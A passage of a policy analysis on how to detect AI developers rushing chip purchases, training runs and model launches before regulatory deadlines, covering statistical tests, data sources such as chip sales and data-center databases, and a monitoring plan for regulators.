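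A company can still use its chips while it delays pretraining. Anthropic could use the time to run smaller experiments or serve customers, and some of those experiments might improve the eventual model. The stated motive may well be sincere, but the company probably lost less than six weeks of progress.

OpenAI had legal as well as safety reasons to slow down after a breach. California's attorney general sued the company in November over how it secured and monitored its tests, according to Focal News. The lawsuit came too late to cause the August pause, but OpenAI could have expected legal trouble from the breach. Its behavior is therefore weak evidence of how a developer without a recent accident would respond to a deadline.

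### Has anyone predicted a rush?

Most criticism of SB 27 has been about how well it would work after April, not what companies might do before then. Lifland and colleagues list two primary concerns and six secondary ones, including the exemption for smaller models, weak verification and low penalties, but they don't list a rush before the deadline. They do worry that the bill could come too late, because one member of their group thinks AI is as likely as not to match the best human AI researchers by May 2027.

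That forecast is also an argument for rushing. If AI is about to speed up AI research, a developer would gain more from an extra month of internal use in March 2027 than from one a year earlier. Amodei's remark about the small gaps between companies adds to this argument. The bill would hold back all the leading US developers together, so one that used a new model heavily before April could keep a lead that the others would struggle to close.

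Those gains are available with or without the bill. Companies in a close race already want to finish models quickly and start using them for research. The bill would cause a rush only if they still had resources they could redirect, such as chips that serve customers or time set aside for safety work. A company already using every available chip for research would have little left to redirect.

Developers might prefer that nobody rushed, but an agreement among them could violate competition law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Amodei has asked Washington for a waiver to let competitors coordinate on safety. Without a waiver, each company has to decide whether to hold back when its rivals might not.

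A government could also leave companies less time to rush. Lifland and colleagues argued in August that the United States could, with little setup time, require developers to slow down, for instance by making them use all their compute to serve customers for a while. A federal order might take effect on the day it is announced, but a state bill goes through months of public debate.

Legislators could reduce the incentive to hurry by averaging the limits over a period that starts before the law takes effect. Suppose a law that begins in April caps research at 40% of a developer's compute, averaged over January to June. A developer with steady total compute that used 70% for research in the first three months could use only 10% in the next three, so it would gain no additional research by hurrying. But companies would have to count work they did before they knew whether the law would pass,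 which raises the same fairness objection as any backdated rule.

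## How can a rush be told apart from ordinary growth?

A sharp rise before a deadline is weak evidence of a rush when a field is growing as fast as AI. If chip purchases grow fivefold a year, they rise by about 50% every quarter (5^(1/4) ≈ 1.5), with or without a rule. A 50% jump in truck sales in the quarter before a new emission standard would stand out, but the same jump in AI chip purchases might be ordinary growth.

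Five tests can help: comparing activity with a forecast from before the announcement, comparing the rise with the later drop, comparing covered activity with activity the rule does not cover, looking for bunching at the cut-off, and repeating the analysis with false deadlines. Each relies on an assumption that is harder to defend when growth is fast.

### When the trend itself bends

Analysts can allow for steady growth by extending the old trend, but the trend may steepen for reasons unrelated to any rule. In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Log-perplexity is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability a model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR (Cotra,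 Denain and Cunningham, 2026), found that log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

February 2026 falls between the two signatures on New York's RAISE Act. Over the next nine months, the old trend implies that log-perplexity would fall by about 0.017, while the new trend implies a fall of 0.117. The RAISE Act is very unlikely to have caused the change, because it gives developers no advantage for finishing a training run early. But an analyst who extended the old trend could mistake the faster fall for a huge rush to train models before January 2027.

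There are several explanations other than a rush. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming together at once. According to gw, OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so it had spare computing power to use once it solved the problem. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small.

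A rush to release can also make research look faster than it is, because Cotra and colleagues plot each model by its release date. Suppose a developer plans to release two models six months apart, and the later one's log-perplexity is 0.05 lower, an improvement of 0.10 a year. If the developer releases the later model a month early, the rate rises to 0.12 a year, although the model is no better.

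Access to a company's internal evidence doesn't necessarily settle what caused an acceleration. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined confidential evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained unsure how to combine it.

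### Forecasting from before the announcement

The most direct test is to forecast activity from data that the rule could not have affected, then add up the differences:

excess = sum of (actual activity − forecast activity), from the announcement to the deadline

The data for the forecast must end before the first credible sign of the rule, or part of the rush will be counted as ordinary growth. Balakrishna and Wilbur could use data up to the day before the Massachusetts notice because almost nobody knew it was coming. Most AI laws are debated in public for months before they pass, so the data would usually have to end much earlier.

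A long anticipation window therefore requires a long forecast, and small errors in the growth rate compound. Suppose an analyst expects fivefold growth a year, but activity would have grown sixfold even without the rule. The table shows the size of the rush the analyst would wrongly detect.

| Time since the forecast began | Actual activity above forecast |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 5% |
| 9 months | 15% |
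| 18 months | 31% |

The last row is about the length of New York's window if it opened when the legislature passed the bill in June 2025.

One way to choose a trend is to test which curve best predicts data left out of the fitting. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this for four measures of AI capability, comparing several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola. Three of the four measures show strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

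This method guards against choosing a curve just because it fits old data closely, but it can't predict a bend that hasn't happened yet. It can also be hard to tell when a bend occurred. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task AI can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024. If a law had been announced in July 2024, one measure would have sped up before the announcement and the other after it.

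Even a good forecast can't show why activity exceeded it. In early 2025, for example, a forecast of H20 orders would have missed the effects of both DeepSeek's new model and expected export controls.

### Does the later drop match the rise?

The second test measures how much of the excess a later shortfall cancels:

share paid back = shortfall ÷ excess

A ratio near one suggests pull-forward, while a ratio near zero suggests last-chance activity or growth that the forecast missed. A ratio well above one suggests that the rule, or something else, also reduced activity after the deadline. These readings assume that the forecast is accurate before and after the deadline and that the analyst waits long enough to see the whole drop.

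If activity is growing, it may never visibly fall after a rush. Suppose a company's chip purchases grow by 50% a quarter, and it moves 30 of them from the quarter after a deadline to the quarter before.

| Chips bought | Two quarters before | Quarter before | Quarter after | Two quarters after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rule | 100 | 150 | 225 | 338 |
| With 30 moved | 100 | 180 | 195 | 338 |

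Growth in purchases slows from 80% to 8% after the deadline, then rises to 73%. Because purchases keep growing throughout, an analyst looking for a fall would wrongly conclude that no one had rushed.

The ratio also changes greatly with the assumed growth rate. The next table uses the same purchases, starting from the same 100 chips.

| Assumed growth per quarter | Growth per year | Excess | Shortfall | Share paid back |
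|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.8-fold | 40 | 1 | 3% |
| 50% | 5.1-fold | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| 60% | 6.6-fold | 20 | 61 | 305% |

All three growth rates could be reasonable guesses for AI, but only the middle row is right. Using the first rate, almost all the extra purchases would appear to be additional, while using the last, the rule would appear to have sharply reduced demand. The ratio is therefore more useful for rifles or trucks, where normal sales change slowly, than for AI chips. An analyst who reports it for AI should show it for several growth rates.

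### Comparing with activity the rule does not cover

If a rule covers large developers but not small ones, the small developers can serve as a comparison group, because their releases may show how fast releases were growing anyway. Suppose large developers go from 8 launches a quarter to 14 just before the deadline, while small developers go from 20 to 25. At the small developers' growth rate of 25%, the large ones would have made 10 launches, so the excess is 4. Subtracting the raw increases would give 6 − 5 = 1, which is misleading because the groups started at different sizes.

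This test assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate without the rule, and that the rule doesn't affect the comparison group. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (Fenaroli, 2026) makes the second assumption an explicit condition. That condition fails if, for example, a comparison company wrongly expects the rule to cover it and rushes too.

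Few AI developers are unaffected by a major rule. The leading companies sell worldwide and often launch everywhere on the same day, so a New York deadline can change a launch date in Japan, which leaves no unaffected country to use as a comparison. Smaller or foreign developers may not have to comply, but they compete with companies that do. If they bring their own launches forward to keep up, comparing the two groups will understate the rush.

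With chips, the comparison can instead overstate the rush. Suppose the covered companies and the uncovered companies would each have bought 100 chips in total, and the factory can make only 200. If the covered companies rush to buy 10 more, the others get 10 fewer. Comparing 110 with 90 then suggests a rush of 20 chips, twice its true size.

Leading developers can also follow different trends when no rule is involved. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), argues that the pace of OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If a law covering only OpenAI had been announced in early 2024, a comparison with Anthropic would have wrongly suggested that the law doubled OpenAI's pace. The same comparison would have been just as misleading for a law announced a year later that covered only Anthropic.

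More data from inside the companies will help somewhat. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's pretraining loss curve, so analysts can check whether both companies sped up at the same time. But Mowshowitz points out that companies divide text into pieces differently and use different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Kaplan also notes that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. If a company hurried that stage before a deadline, its loss curve would not change.

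The small number of companies makes it hard to rule out chance. If an analyst compares one covered developer with five others, the covered one has a one-in-six chance of showing the largest increase by luck, so even the most extreme result possible would fall well short of the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

### How a rush spoils a before-and-after study

Researchers often measure a rule's effect with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the covered group. Suppose covered developers normally make 10 launches a quarter. They make 14 in the quarter before a deadline and 6 in the quarter after, while other developers make 10 in each. The estimated effect is (6 − 14) − (10 − 10) = −8 launches. But the covered developers only moved four launches forward, so their count after the deadline was four below normal, and their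 total for the two quarters didn't change.

Fenaroli gives the correction as a formula:

true effect = estimate + anticipation − trend difference

In this example, the coming rule raised activity by 4 in the last period before it began, so anticipation is 4. Without the rule, the covered group would have grown at the same rate as the comparison group, so the trend difference is 0. The true effect for the quarter is −8 + 4 − 0 = −4.

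In practice, analysts know neither correction. They see only that covered launches rose by four more than other launches before the deadline. That could be a rush of four launches, a trend difference of four, or a rush of six partly offset by a trend difference of −2. Malani and Reif offer no test that sharply distinguishes these explanations. Finding no early difference isn't conclusive either, because the usual tests often miss differences large enough to matter.

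Malani and Reif show that the estimated effect of a law can depend on whether an early change is treated as anticipation. They studied US states that capped punitive damages, the extra payments that courts order to punish serious misconduct. The caps made practicing medicine less risky, and the number of doctors began to rise before the caps took effect. When the researchers ignored anticipation, the caps appeared to increase the supply of doctors by 1.1%. When they treated the early rise as anticipation, the estimate was 1.5% to 2.6%, with a further effect of 0.9% to 1.9% in each of the two years before the caps.

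Their model makes today's activity depend on both current and expected rules:

activity today = effect of today's rule + effect of the rule expected next year + effect of the rule expected the year after + …

One version stops after a fixed number of years. The other continues indefinitely, with each effect a constant fraction of the one before. The second suits the doctors, whose response went in the same direction before and after the caps. It would not suit a rush, because it assumes that people who will do less of something under a rule also do less of it beforehand, and in a rush they do more. Ignoring anticipation made the effect on doctors look too small, whereas ignoring a rush makes a restriction's effect look too large.

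In the launch example, starting the comparison a quarter earlier, before anyone expected the rule, gives 6 − 10 = −4, the right answer for that quarter. But the groups must then follow the same trend for longer. If covered launches would have outgrown the others by one a quarter, a comparison over two quarters is wrong by two launches instead of one. Sant'Anna (2025), in *Causal Inference using Difference-in-Differences*, warns that when anticipation and different trends occur together, researchers may detect neither.

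Another remedy is to study the announcement instead of the rule. Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, illustrate the difference with an invented case. Officials decide to seize cars with a dangerous defect but need two days to find the owners, who hear the news and stop driving immediately. The seizure itself then prevents no accidents, but the decision to seize the cars prevents an average of four in each affected region on the second day. For an AI rule, measuring from the announcement would count any rush as part of the policy's effect. This is useful for judging the policy as a whole, but researchers would still have to estimate what would have happened without the announcement.

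Researchers can also give a range instead of picking one explanation. Suppose an analyst assumes that none, some or all of the four-launch rise was anticipation, and that the trend difference was no larger after the deadline than before it. Fenaroli's method then puts the true effect between −12 and −4 launches. If all of the rise was anticipation, the effect is −4. If none was, the trend difference before the deadline was four launches, and a difference of up to four in either direction afterward gives −12 to −4. If the later difference could be twice as large, the range widens to between −16 and 0, and the analyst can't be sure that the rule reduced launches.

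Fenaroli applies this method to Medicare's prescription drug coverage, which the US government announced two years before it began. The early announcement gave older people a reason to delay buying medicine until they were covered. Allowing for this possible delay weakens the evidence that the program increased drug spending. The conclusion still holds if the difference in trends was no larger after the program began than before.

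### Looking for bunching at the cut-off

If developers are trying to qualify for an exemption, launches should cluster just before the cut-off, with a gap just after it. Analysts call this bunching:

bunching = extra launches before the cut-off ÷ normal launches per month

In the earlier timing model, developers normally make three launches a month and bring 4.5 forward, so bunching is 4.5 ÷ 3 = 1.5 months. Without a capacity limit, this is also the furthest any launch moves. If moving a launch costs $10 million a month, avoiding the rule must be worth about $15 million. Bunching can therefore help estimate how much avoiding a rule is worth to companies, as well as whether they rushed. With a capacity limit, it would underestimate that value.

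The test assumes that launches would have been spread evenly around the date without the law, but legal deadlines often fall at unusual times of year. New York's and California's laws both start on January 1, when many staff are on vacation, and the EU's main dates are in August. Companies might avoid launching in early January even without a law. Researchers can check for this by looking at the same weeks in years without a deadline, but few such years had AI model releases at anything like today's pace.

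Bunching can also occur at a compute threshold. A developer might train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations to stay below New York's limit of 10^26. This avoids the rule but is not a rush, because the developer gets the same exemption whenever it trains the model. Such models should keep appearing after the deadline, whereas a rush should end there. Threshold bunching is hard to see from outside because estimates of training compute are rough. If an outsider's estimate is 20% too high, the model appears to have used 1.08 × 10^26 operations, which is above the limit.

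### Trying false deadlines

An analyst can repeat the whole calculation for dates when no rule was about to start. If the method often finds a "rush" before these false deadlines, its result for the real one means little. A simple measure is:

p = (1 + false deadlines with an excess at least as large) ÷ (1 + all false deadlines)

Epoch AI's list gives a rough example for the EU's August 2025 deadline. Across six four-week periods around that date, developers released four models in the period just before it and at least four in three of the other five, so p = (1 + 3) ÷ (1 + 5) = 67%. The number of releases just before the deadline was therefore not unusual.

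With only five false deadlines, however, the p-value cannot fall below one in six. Reaching 5% takes at least 19. If each covers two months, they span more than three years, and the trend in AI would change at least once in that time. The analyst should therefore compare how far each period exceeded its own forecast rather than raw counts. The false deadlines should also fall outside periods when companies may be anticipating other rules, which is becoming difficult as California, New York and the EU add new dates.

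Another check is to keep the real deadline but study something the rule should not affect. For example, a rule on releases gives companies no direct reason to hire more salespeople. If sales hiring jumps as much as releases do, general growth is a more likely explanation than the rule.

### How many launches would be enough?

Even if analysts knew the normal rate exactly, a rush might be too small to detect. Suppose developers normally make six launches in two months, and each happens independently of the others. The Poisson formula gives the probability of exactly k launches when the average is m:

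P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

When m is 6, the chance of 10 or more launches is 8.4%, and the chance of 11 or more is 4.3%. An analyst who wants no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm must therefore see at least 11 launches before concluding that there was a rush. If the rule causes the rush in the timing model, the average rises by 4.5 launches to 10.5, a 75% increase. The count would then reach 11 only 48% of the time, so the analyst would miss the rush more often than not.

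The table shows the chance of detecting the smaller rushes that the timing model predicts when capacity is limited.

| Extra launches possible per month | Launches that move | Average in two months | Chance of seeing 11 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 4.5 | 10.5 | 48% |
| 9 | 3.4 | 9.4 | 34% |
| 3 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 21% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 7.1 | 11% |

Comparing launches before and after the deadline makes the rush easier to detect. With no capacity limit, the rush reduces the average number of launches in the two months after the deadline from six to 1.5. Without a rush, each launch would be equally likely to fall on either side. If 12 launches occurred in the four months around the deadline, at least ten would have to come before it to reject chance at the 5% level. This test would detect the rush about 80% of the time.

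But the test assumes that a launch is equally likely to come before or after New Year. If developers normally launch half as many models in January and February as in November and December, at least 10 of 12 launches would come before New Year 18% of the time without any rush. The test therefore depends on knowing how much launches usually slow after New Year, even though it seemed to need no forecast.

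Clustering also makes detection harder. Developers often release several versions of a model together, and one company's launch may prompt another's. Suppose models always come out in pairs, with an average of three pairs in two months. The average is still six models, but the count varies more. The chance of seeing 11 or more rises to 8.4%, so the old standard would cause twice as many false alarms.

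The normal rate is also uncertain. Suppose averages of four, six and eight launches are equally likely, and the rush adds 4.5 launches to the true average. The next table compares the three cases, using the lowest count that keeps the risk of a false alarm at or below 5%.

| Situation | Models needed | Chance of detecting the rush |
|---|---|---|
| Independent launches, normal average known | 11 | 48% |
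| Models come out in pairs | 14 | 28% |
| Normal average could be 4, 6 or 8 | 12 | 37% |

Counting same-day releases as one launch removes the simplest kind of clustering. It doesn't help when a company launches a few days after a rival, because those launches are counted separately even though they are related.

Combining several deadlines would make rushes easier to detect if each deadline caused a similar one. For three deadlines, the normal total would be 18 launches, and an analyst would need to see at least 26 to detect a rush. If each deadline added 4.5 launches, the chance of detection would rise to 86%, but if only one did, the chance would be 26%. Companies have different incentives to launch early under the European, Californian and New York rules, so it would be risky to assume that they respond to all three in the same way.

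A negative result is therefore often uninformative, because a test with only a 28% chance of finding a rush will usually miss one that happened. Before the deadline, analysts should calculate that chance and fix the period, activity and forecast they will use. Otherwise they can try different periods until one appears to show a rush.

### Reading the tests together

The table below shows what each explanation predicts. Last-chance activity would match the pull-forward column, but without the later drop. The explanations can overlap, since a company may hurry to beat both a rule and a rival. If the results conflict, or change when the analyst uses another reasonable growth rate, the data aren't enough to tell the explanations apart.

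| Test | Pull-forward | Stockpiling | Competition | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deadline | Activity above forecast | Purchases above forecast, but use in line with it | Activity above forecast when rivals are active | In line with a forecast that has the right growth rate |
| After the deadline | Activity below forecast by about the same amount, then back to normal | Purchases below forecast while buyers use up their reserve | No regular drop | Continued growth |
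| Activity the rule does not cover | Little change | Little change | Rises if the same rivals are involved | Rises at a similar rate |
| Around the cut-off | Cluster just before, gap just after | Deliveries cluster just before | Clusters follow rivals' launches | No cluster |
| False deadlines | Real deadline stands out | Real deadline stands out | Similar clusters at other times | Similar rises at other times |
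| Most useful extra evidence | Plans that show a later original date | Chips in storage | Launches moved after a rival's announcement | The same growth before anyone expected the rule |

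## What would a monitor have to observe, and who holds the data?

No government keeps a register of AI activity like the one Massachusetts keeps of gun sales. Anyone can follow chip sales, data-center construction and model launches, though with gaps and delays. For the most part, only developers can see their training plans and internal use, the activities they would have most reason to rush before a limit on AI development.

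The gun register had errors. Balakrishna and Wilbur cite research in which dealers couldn't find the sales record for 2.2% of the guns that police asked them to trace. But the register could be compared with federal background checks. The register's yearly totals had a correlation of 0.97 with those checks for handguns and 0.96 for rifles and shotguns, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. An AI monitor would also need dated records that began before anyone expected the rule, and a second source to check them against.

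### Chips

Apart from order books, the main sources on chip purchases are public.

| Source | Who holds it | How often, and how late | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Nvidia and other chip sellers | Quarterly, about a month late | Changes from month to month, and who ends up using the chips |
| TSMC's sales | TSMC | Monthly, about ten days late | How much comes from AI chips |
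| Trade statistics | Governments of Taiwan, the United States and others | Monthly, one to five weeks late | The difference between AI servers and some other computers |
| Order books | Suppliers and buyers | Continuous, but private | Whether the buyer will receive the chips |
| Rental prices | Cloud marketplaces | Daily | Chips that developers own or rent on long contracts |

Quarterly accounts can hide a rush completely. Suppose a limit on chip purchases starts on July 1, and buyers who normally take 100 chips a month move 30 purchases from July to June. Nvidia's second quarter runs from about the start of May to the end of July, so the accounts published in late August would cover 100 + 130 + 70 = 300 chips, the same as without the rule.

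Orders would show the rush sooner, but Nvidia doesn't publish them by month. Outsiders depend on leaks, like those behind the H20 figures, or on indirect signs such as the purchase commitments to suppliers that Nvidia reports in its accounts, which tend to rise when it expects more demand. For exports that need a license, the US government can see from the applications who wants the chips and how many, but it has no such record of sales within the United States.

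Even the seller may not know where its chips end up. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes congressional hearings about Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied knowing of any diversion, and Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier claim to have "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed.

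### Data centers

Epoch AI also publishes a database of large AI data centers. Its *Methodology* says the database covered about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The consultancy SemiAnalysis also tracks data centers by satellite but sells its results to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

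Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, permits and satellite images, then estimates their size from the cooling equipment outside. A statistical model converts the number and size of the fans into cooling capacity. Two further steps give the number of chips:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × equipment overhead)

IT power is the electricity the computers can draw, and the overheads allow for everything else that produces heat or uses power. Suppose a site has 100 megawatts of IT power and each chip draws one kilowatt. With an equipment overhead of 1.74, which Epoch AI uses for many servers, the site can run about 57,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For this site, that would mean between about 41,000 and 80,000 chips.

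That error matters less for detecting a rush than changes in the database's coverage do. If Epoch AI overestimates a site's capacity by the same 20% in March and June, its estimate of the site's percentage growth is still correct. But if the database grew from covering 40% of the world's capacity to covering 46%, it would show 15% growth even if nobody had installed a chip. A monitor should therefore follow a fixed list of sites.

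The database is poorly suited to finding stockpiles. A chip that it doesn't count could be in a warehouse or in a small data center that Epoch AI hasn't found. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site contains, it assumes that companies install chips one quarter after buying them, so these estimates would not show whether companies had stored chips for longer.

A company can't build a new site in time to beat a rule that is six months away. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives construction times of just over a year to about 3.6 years. But large sites open in stages, so a company could finish the next building sooner. Monitors could save Epoch AI's expected opening dates now and check later which buildings opened early. Permits for backup generators often give earlier warning of a new site, though companies may change their plans after local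 governments grant the permits.

None of this shows what the chips are doing. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* points out that the same site may run experiments, train models or serve customers. The contracts that show which developer uses a site are often secret. A utility can measure how much electricity a site draws, which would help a regulator find idle chips, but a chip draws power whether it is training a model or answering customers.

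### Training

The European Commission should learn of a large training run before it ends. Developers must notify it of a model with systemic risk "without delay", according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), and Article 52 of the AI Act allows at most two weeks. The two weeks start when training passes 10^25 operations, or earlier if the developer already knows that it will. In the earlier example, a developer with 50,000 chips performs 1.7 × 10^24 operations a day, so it would pass the threshold on day six of an 87-day run. It would have to notify the Commission by about day 20, even if it could not have known sooner that it would pass the threshold.

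The Commission keeps these notices confidential, although the Act requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A notice shows that the run exists, but not whether the developer brought it forward. A developer that doesn't plan to offer the model in the EU may not have to send one.

In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have been more useful for detecting a rush. It appeared in the Federal Register (2024) and covered two activities:

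- training a model with more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring or building a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second and very fast connections between machines

The second threshold is equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, by Epoch AI's figures. Companies would have reported every quarter, on fixed dates, listing their plans for the next six months. The department would then have sent questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer.

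The forward-looking part matters because a training run could be over before a report on past activity arrived. At 40% of its rated speed, a cluster just above the threshold could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. If a company's January notice listed a run for June and its April notice moved the run to April, the department would see the change without having to forecast how fast the industry was growing. Companies revise their plans for many reasons, so the department would have to compare such changes with those made before anyone expected the rule.

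The quarterly notices never began. The proposal carried out an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department had made the rule final. The department's authority came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, so a later administration might be able to ask for similar notices without a new AI law.

### Launches

Launch dates are public, but lists of them are incomplete, and their editors add models and correct dates later. A monitor should therefore keep its own log of each launch, recording the date, the countries where the model is available, and whether it is a new model or an update.

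How long outside testers had with a model may reveal more about rushing than the launch date does. If a developer normally gives testers four weeks but gives them ten days just before a deadline, it has probably hurried. Developers sometimes publish the length of testing in system cards, but the public can read these only once the model is out. The testers know sooner, though their contracts may forbid them to disclose it. A regulator could require developers to report the date testing began. It should compare each launch with earlier ones by the same developer, because better tools also shorten testing.

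Employees would also know about a rushed launch. California's SB 53 protects staff who report certain risks or violations, according to a California Assembly analysis. But launching a model early is legal, so the law might not protect someone who reports only that the company has moved up the launch.

### Internal use

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Such reports need not reveal how much computing a developer uses for research. California's Office of Emergency Services must set up a system to receive developers' incident reports and risk assessments, as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* notes. The legislature dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030, which might have let outsiders check what developers reported.

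Several proposals would give authorities or the public a closer view.

| Proposal | What it would add | Limits as a way to detect a rush |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 27 | Monthly public reports on how developers divide their compute among research, reducing risks and serving customers | Independent verification starts only in October 2028 |
| California's AB 1 | Outside evaluators embedded in developers | They may arrive after a rush has begun |
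| Federal SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators who test models before internal or external use | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* gives the details of SB 27's reports. Mowshowitz describes AB 1 as a tougher version of SB 53, with a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. They also report that the White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Those auditors might see a rush to use models internally before regulators do, depending on what the developers let them inspect.

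*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how AI is changing AI research and recommends that governments create confidential reporting systems, perhaps publishing only industry totals. The most useful of these measures for detecting a rush is how a company divides its compute, because it can change within days. Chan, Padarath and colleagues consider this relatively straightforward for companies to track, and think outside researchers could estimate it from public sources. Staff numbers, also among the 14 measures, change too slowly to reveal a short rush.

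All these reports would be much more useful if they began before the limits did. If SB 27's first report covered the month its cap began, it could show research falling but not whether research had risen the month before. A law could require reports as soon as it passed and delay only the limits.

### What would change first

Some signs of a rush would appear while a regulator could still respond, while others could only confirm it afterward.

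| Sign | When it would appear | Who would see it first | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chip orders | Months before the deadline | Suppliers | Demand for a popular new model |
| Higher rental prices | Soon after developers look for extra chips | Anyone | A chip shortage |
| More compute for research | Weeks or months before | Developers | A planned training run |
| Shorter testing | The last month or two | Developers and testers | Better testing tools |
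| A cluster of launches | The last days or weeks | Anyone | Competition |
| A gap in launches | One to three months after | Anyone | Holidays |
| Idle chips | Months after | Data-center operators | Delays in construction or power supply |

Early signs are easy to misread because companies can still change their plans or, like the Chinese buyers of H20 chips, fail to carry them out. Later signs are better evidence, but they appear only after the deadline has passed.

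The signs of a rush depend on what companies are hurrying. A developer with a finished model can launch it early without buying or renting more chips, so steady chip prices don't rule out a rush to launch. A developer that wants to run more experiments might divert chips it uses to serve customers. Outsiders could then notice slower service or tighter usage limits, though a surge of new customers can cause the same problems.

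A regulator can sometimes act without knowing why a developer has sped up. If a developer suddenly halves its testing time for a powerful model, the regulator has good reason to ask about it, whether the developer is trying to get ahead of a rule or a competitor.

### A plan for a rule six months away

Suppose lawmakers introduce a bill in October 2026 and pass it in early January 2027. From July 1, developers will need government approval before launching a frontier model, but models already on the market are exempt.

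In January, the monitor should publish a list of the developers it will count, its definition of a launch, the result it would treat as a rush, and its forecast, using data that end in September 2026, before the bill appeared. The same document should include the tests described earlier, including false deadlines and the chance of missing a real rush. The monitor should save dated copies of every public list it uses, so it can tell a new launch from an old one that an editor has just added.

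Launches will probably be too few for a simple count to detect a moderate rush. A regulator could get better evidence by asking each developer for the launch dates it had planned as of September. Bookings with outside testers and reservations of computing time would help confirm them. Suppose these records show ten launches planned for July and August, and launches normally happen two weeks later than planned. If six of the ten models came out in June, that would be strong evidence of a rush, however fast the industry was growing. Outside researchers can't demand these records, so they would have to rely mainly on testing times and launch dates.

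| Period | What the monitor does |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | Publishes its tests and forecast, saves the public lists, and requests old plans if it has the power to do so |
| January to June | Records launches, testing times, rental prices and usage limits every week, and trade figures and any reports on compute every month |
| July to December | Collects the same data in the same way |
| March 2028 | Publishes its findings, after the last quarterly accounts for 2027 have come out |

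A monitor should keep collecting data for at least six months after the deadline, because a drop in July might be an ordinary summer lull. If launches return to normal by autumn and the total matches the forecast, the rush probably brought planned launches forward. A rule on chips or training may require a year or more of further data, because buyers can take months to use up a reserve and an early model can speed up work on the next one.

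The monitor should release its interim data without declaring whether there has been a rush. It should also decide in January which results would be inconclusive. Otherwise, it may treat weak evidence as proof that everyone behaved normally.

### Cost, trade secrets and relabeling

Companies may object that reporting takes too much time. The Commerce Department estimated that its 2024 proposal would take new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, and that between zero and 15 companies were above its thresholds. If 15 companies reported, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or about $67,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. That is little for a company training frontier models, given Epoch AI's estimate that a data center with one gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion. The department may have underestimated the work, since it could ask wide-ranging follow-up questions, and monthly reports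 with independent checks would cost more. A regulator could limit the cost by asking only for records that companies already keep.

Trade secrets are a more serious concern. A rival could profit from knowing when a developer plans to launch a model or how much compute it has set aside for research. The 2024 proposal would have kept companies' answers confidential. Publishing only industry totals also protects companies, but totals can hide a rush. If five developers of equal size each use 60% of their compute for research and one raises its share to 75%, the average rises by only three percentage points. The regulator should therefore see each company's figures even if the public sees only the total. Publishing sensitive figures only after the deadline may also be wise, because a developer that learns its rivals are hurrying may hurry too. Confidential figures can still leak, so the regulator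 should collect no more detail than it needs.

Companies could also avoid detection by relabeling their work, such as by describing capabilities research as safety research, or internal use of a new model as testing. Suppose a developer reports that capabilities research fell from 60 to 50 units of compute while safety research rose from 10 to 20. If it still has the same 100 safety researchers, compute per safety researcher appears to have doubled. The increase could be genuine, since AI agents let a small team run many more experiments. An auditor could find out by checking a random sample of the computing jobs labeled as safety work.
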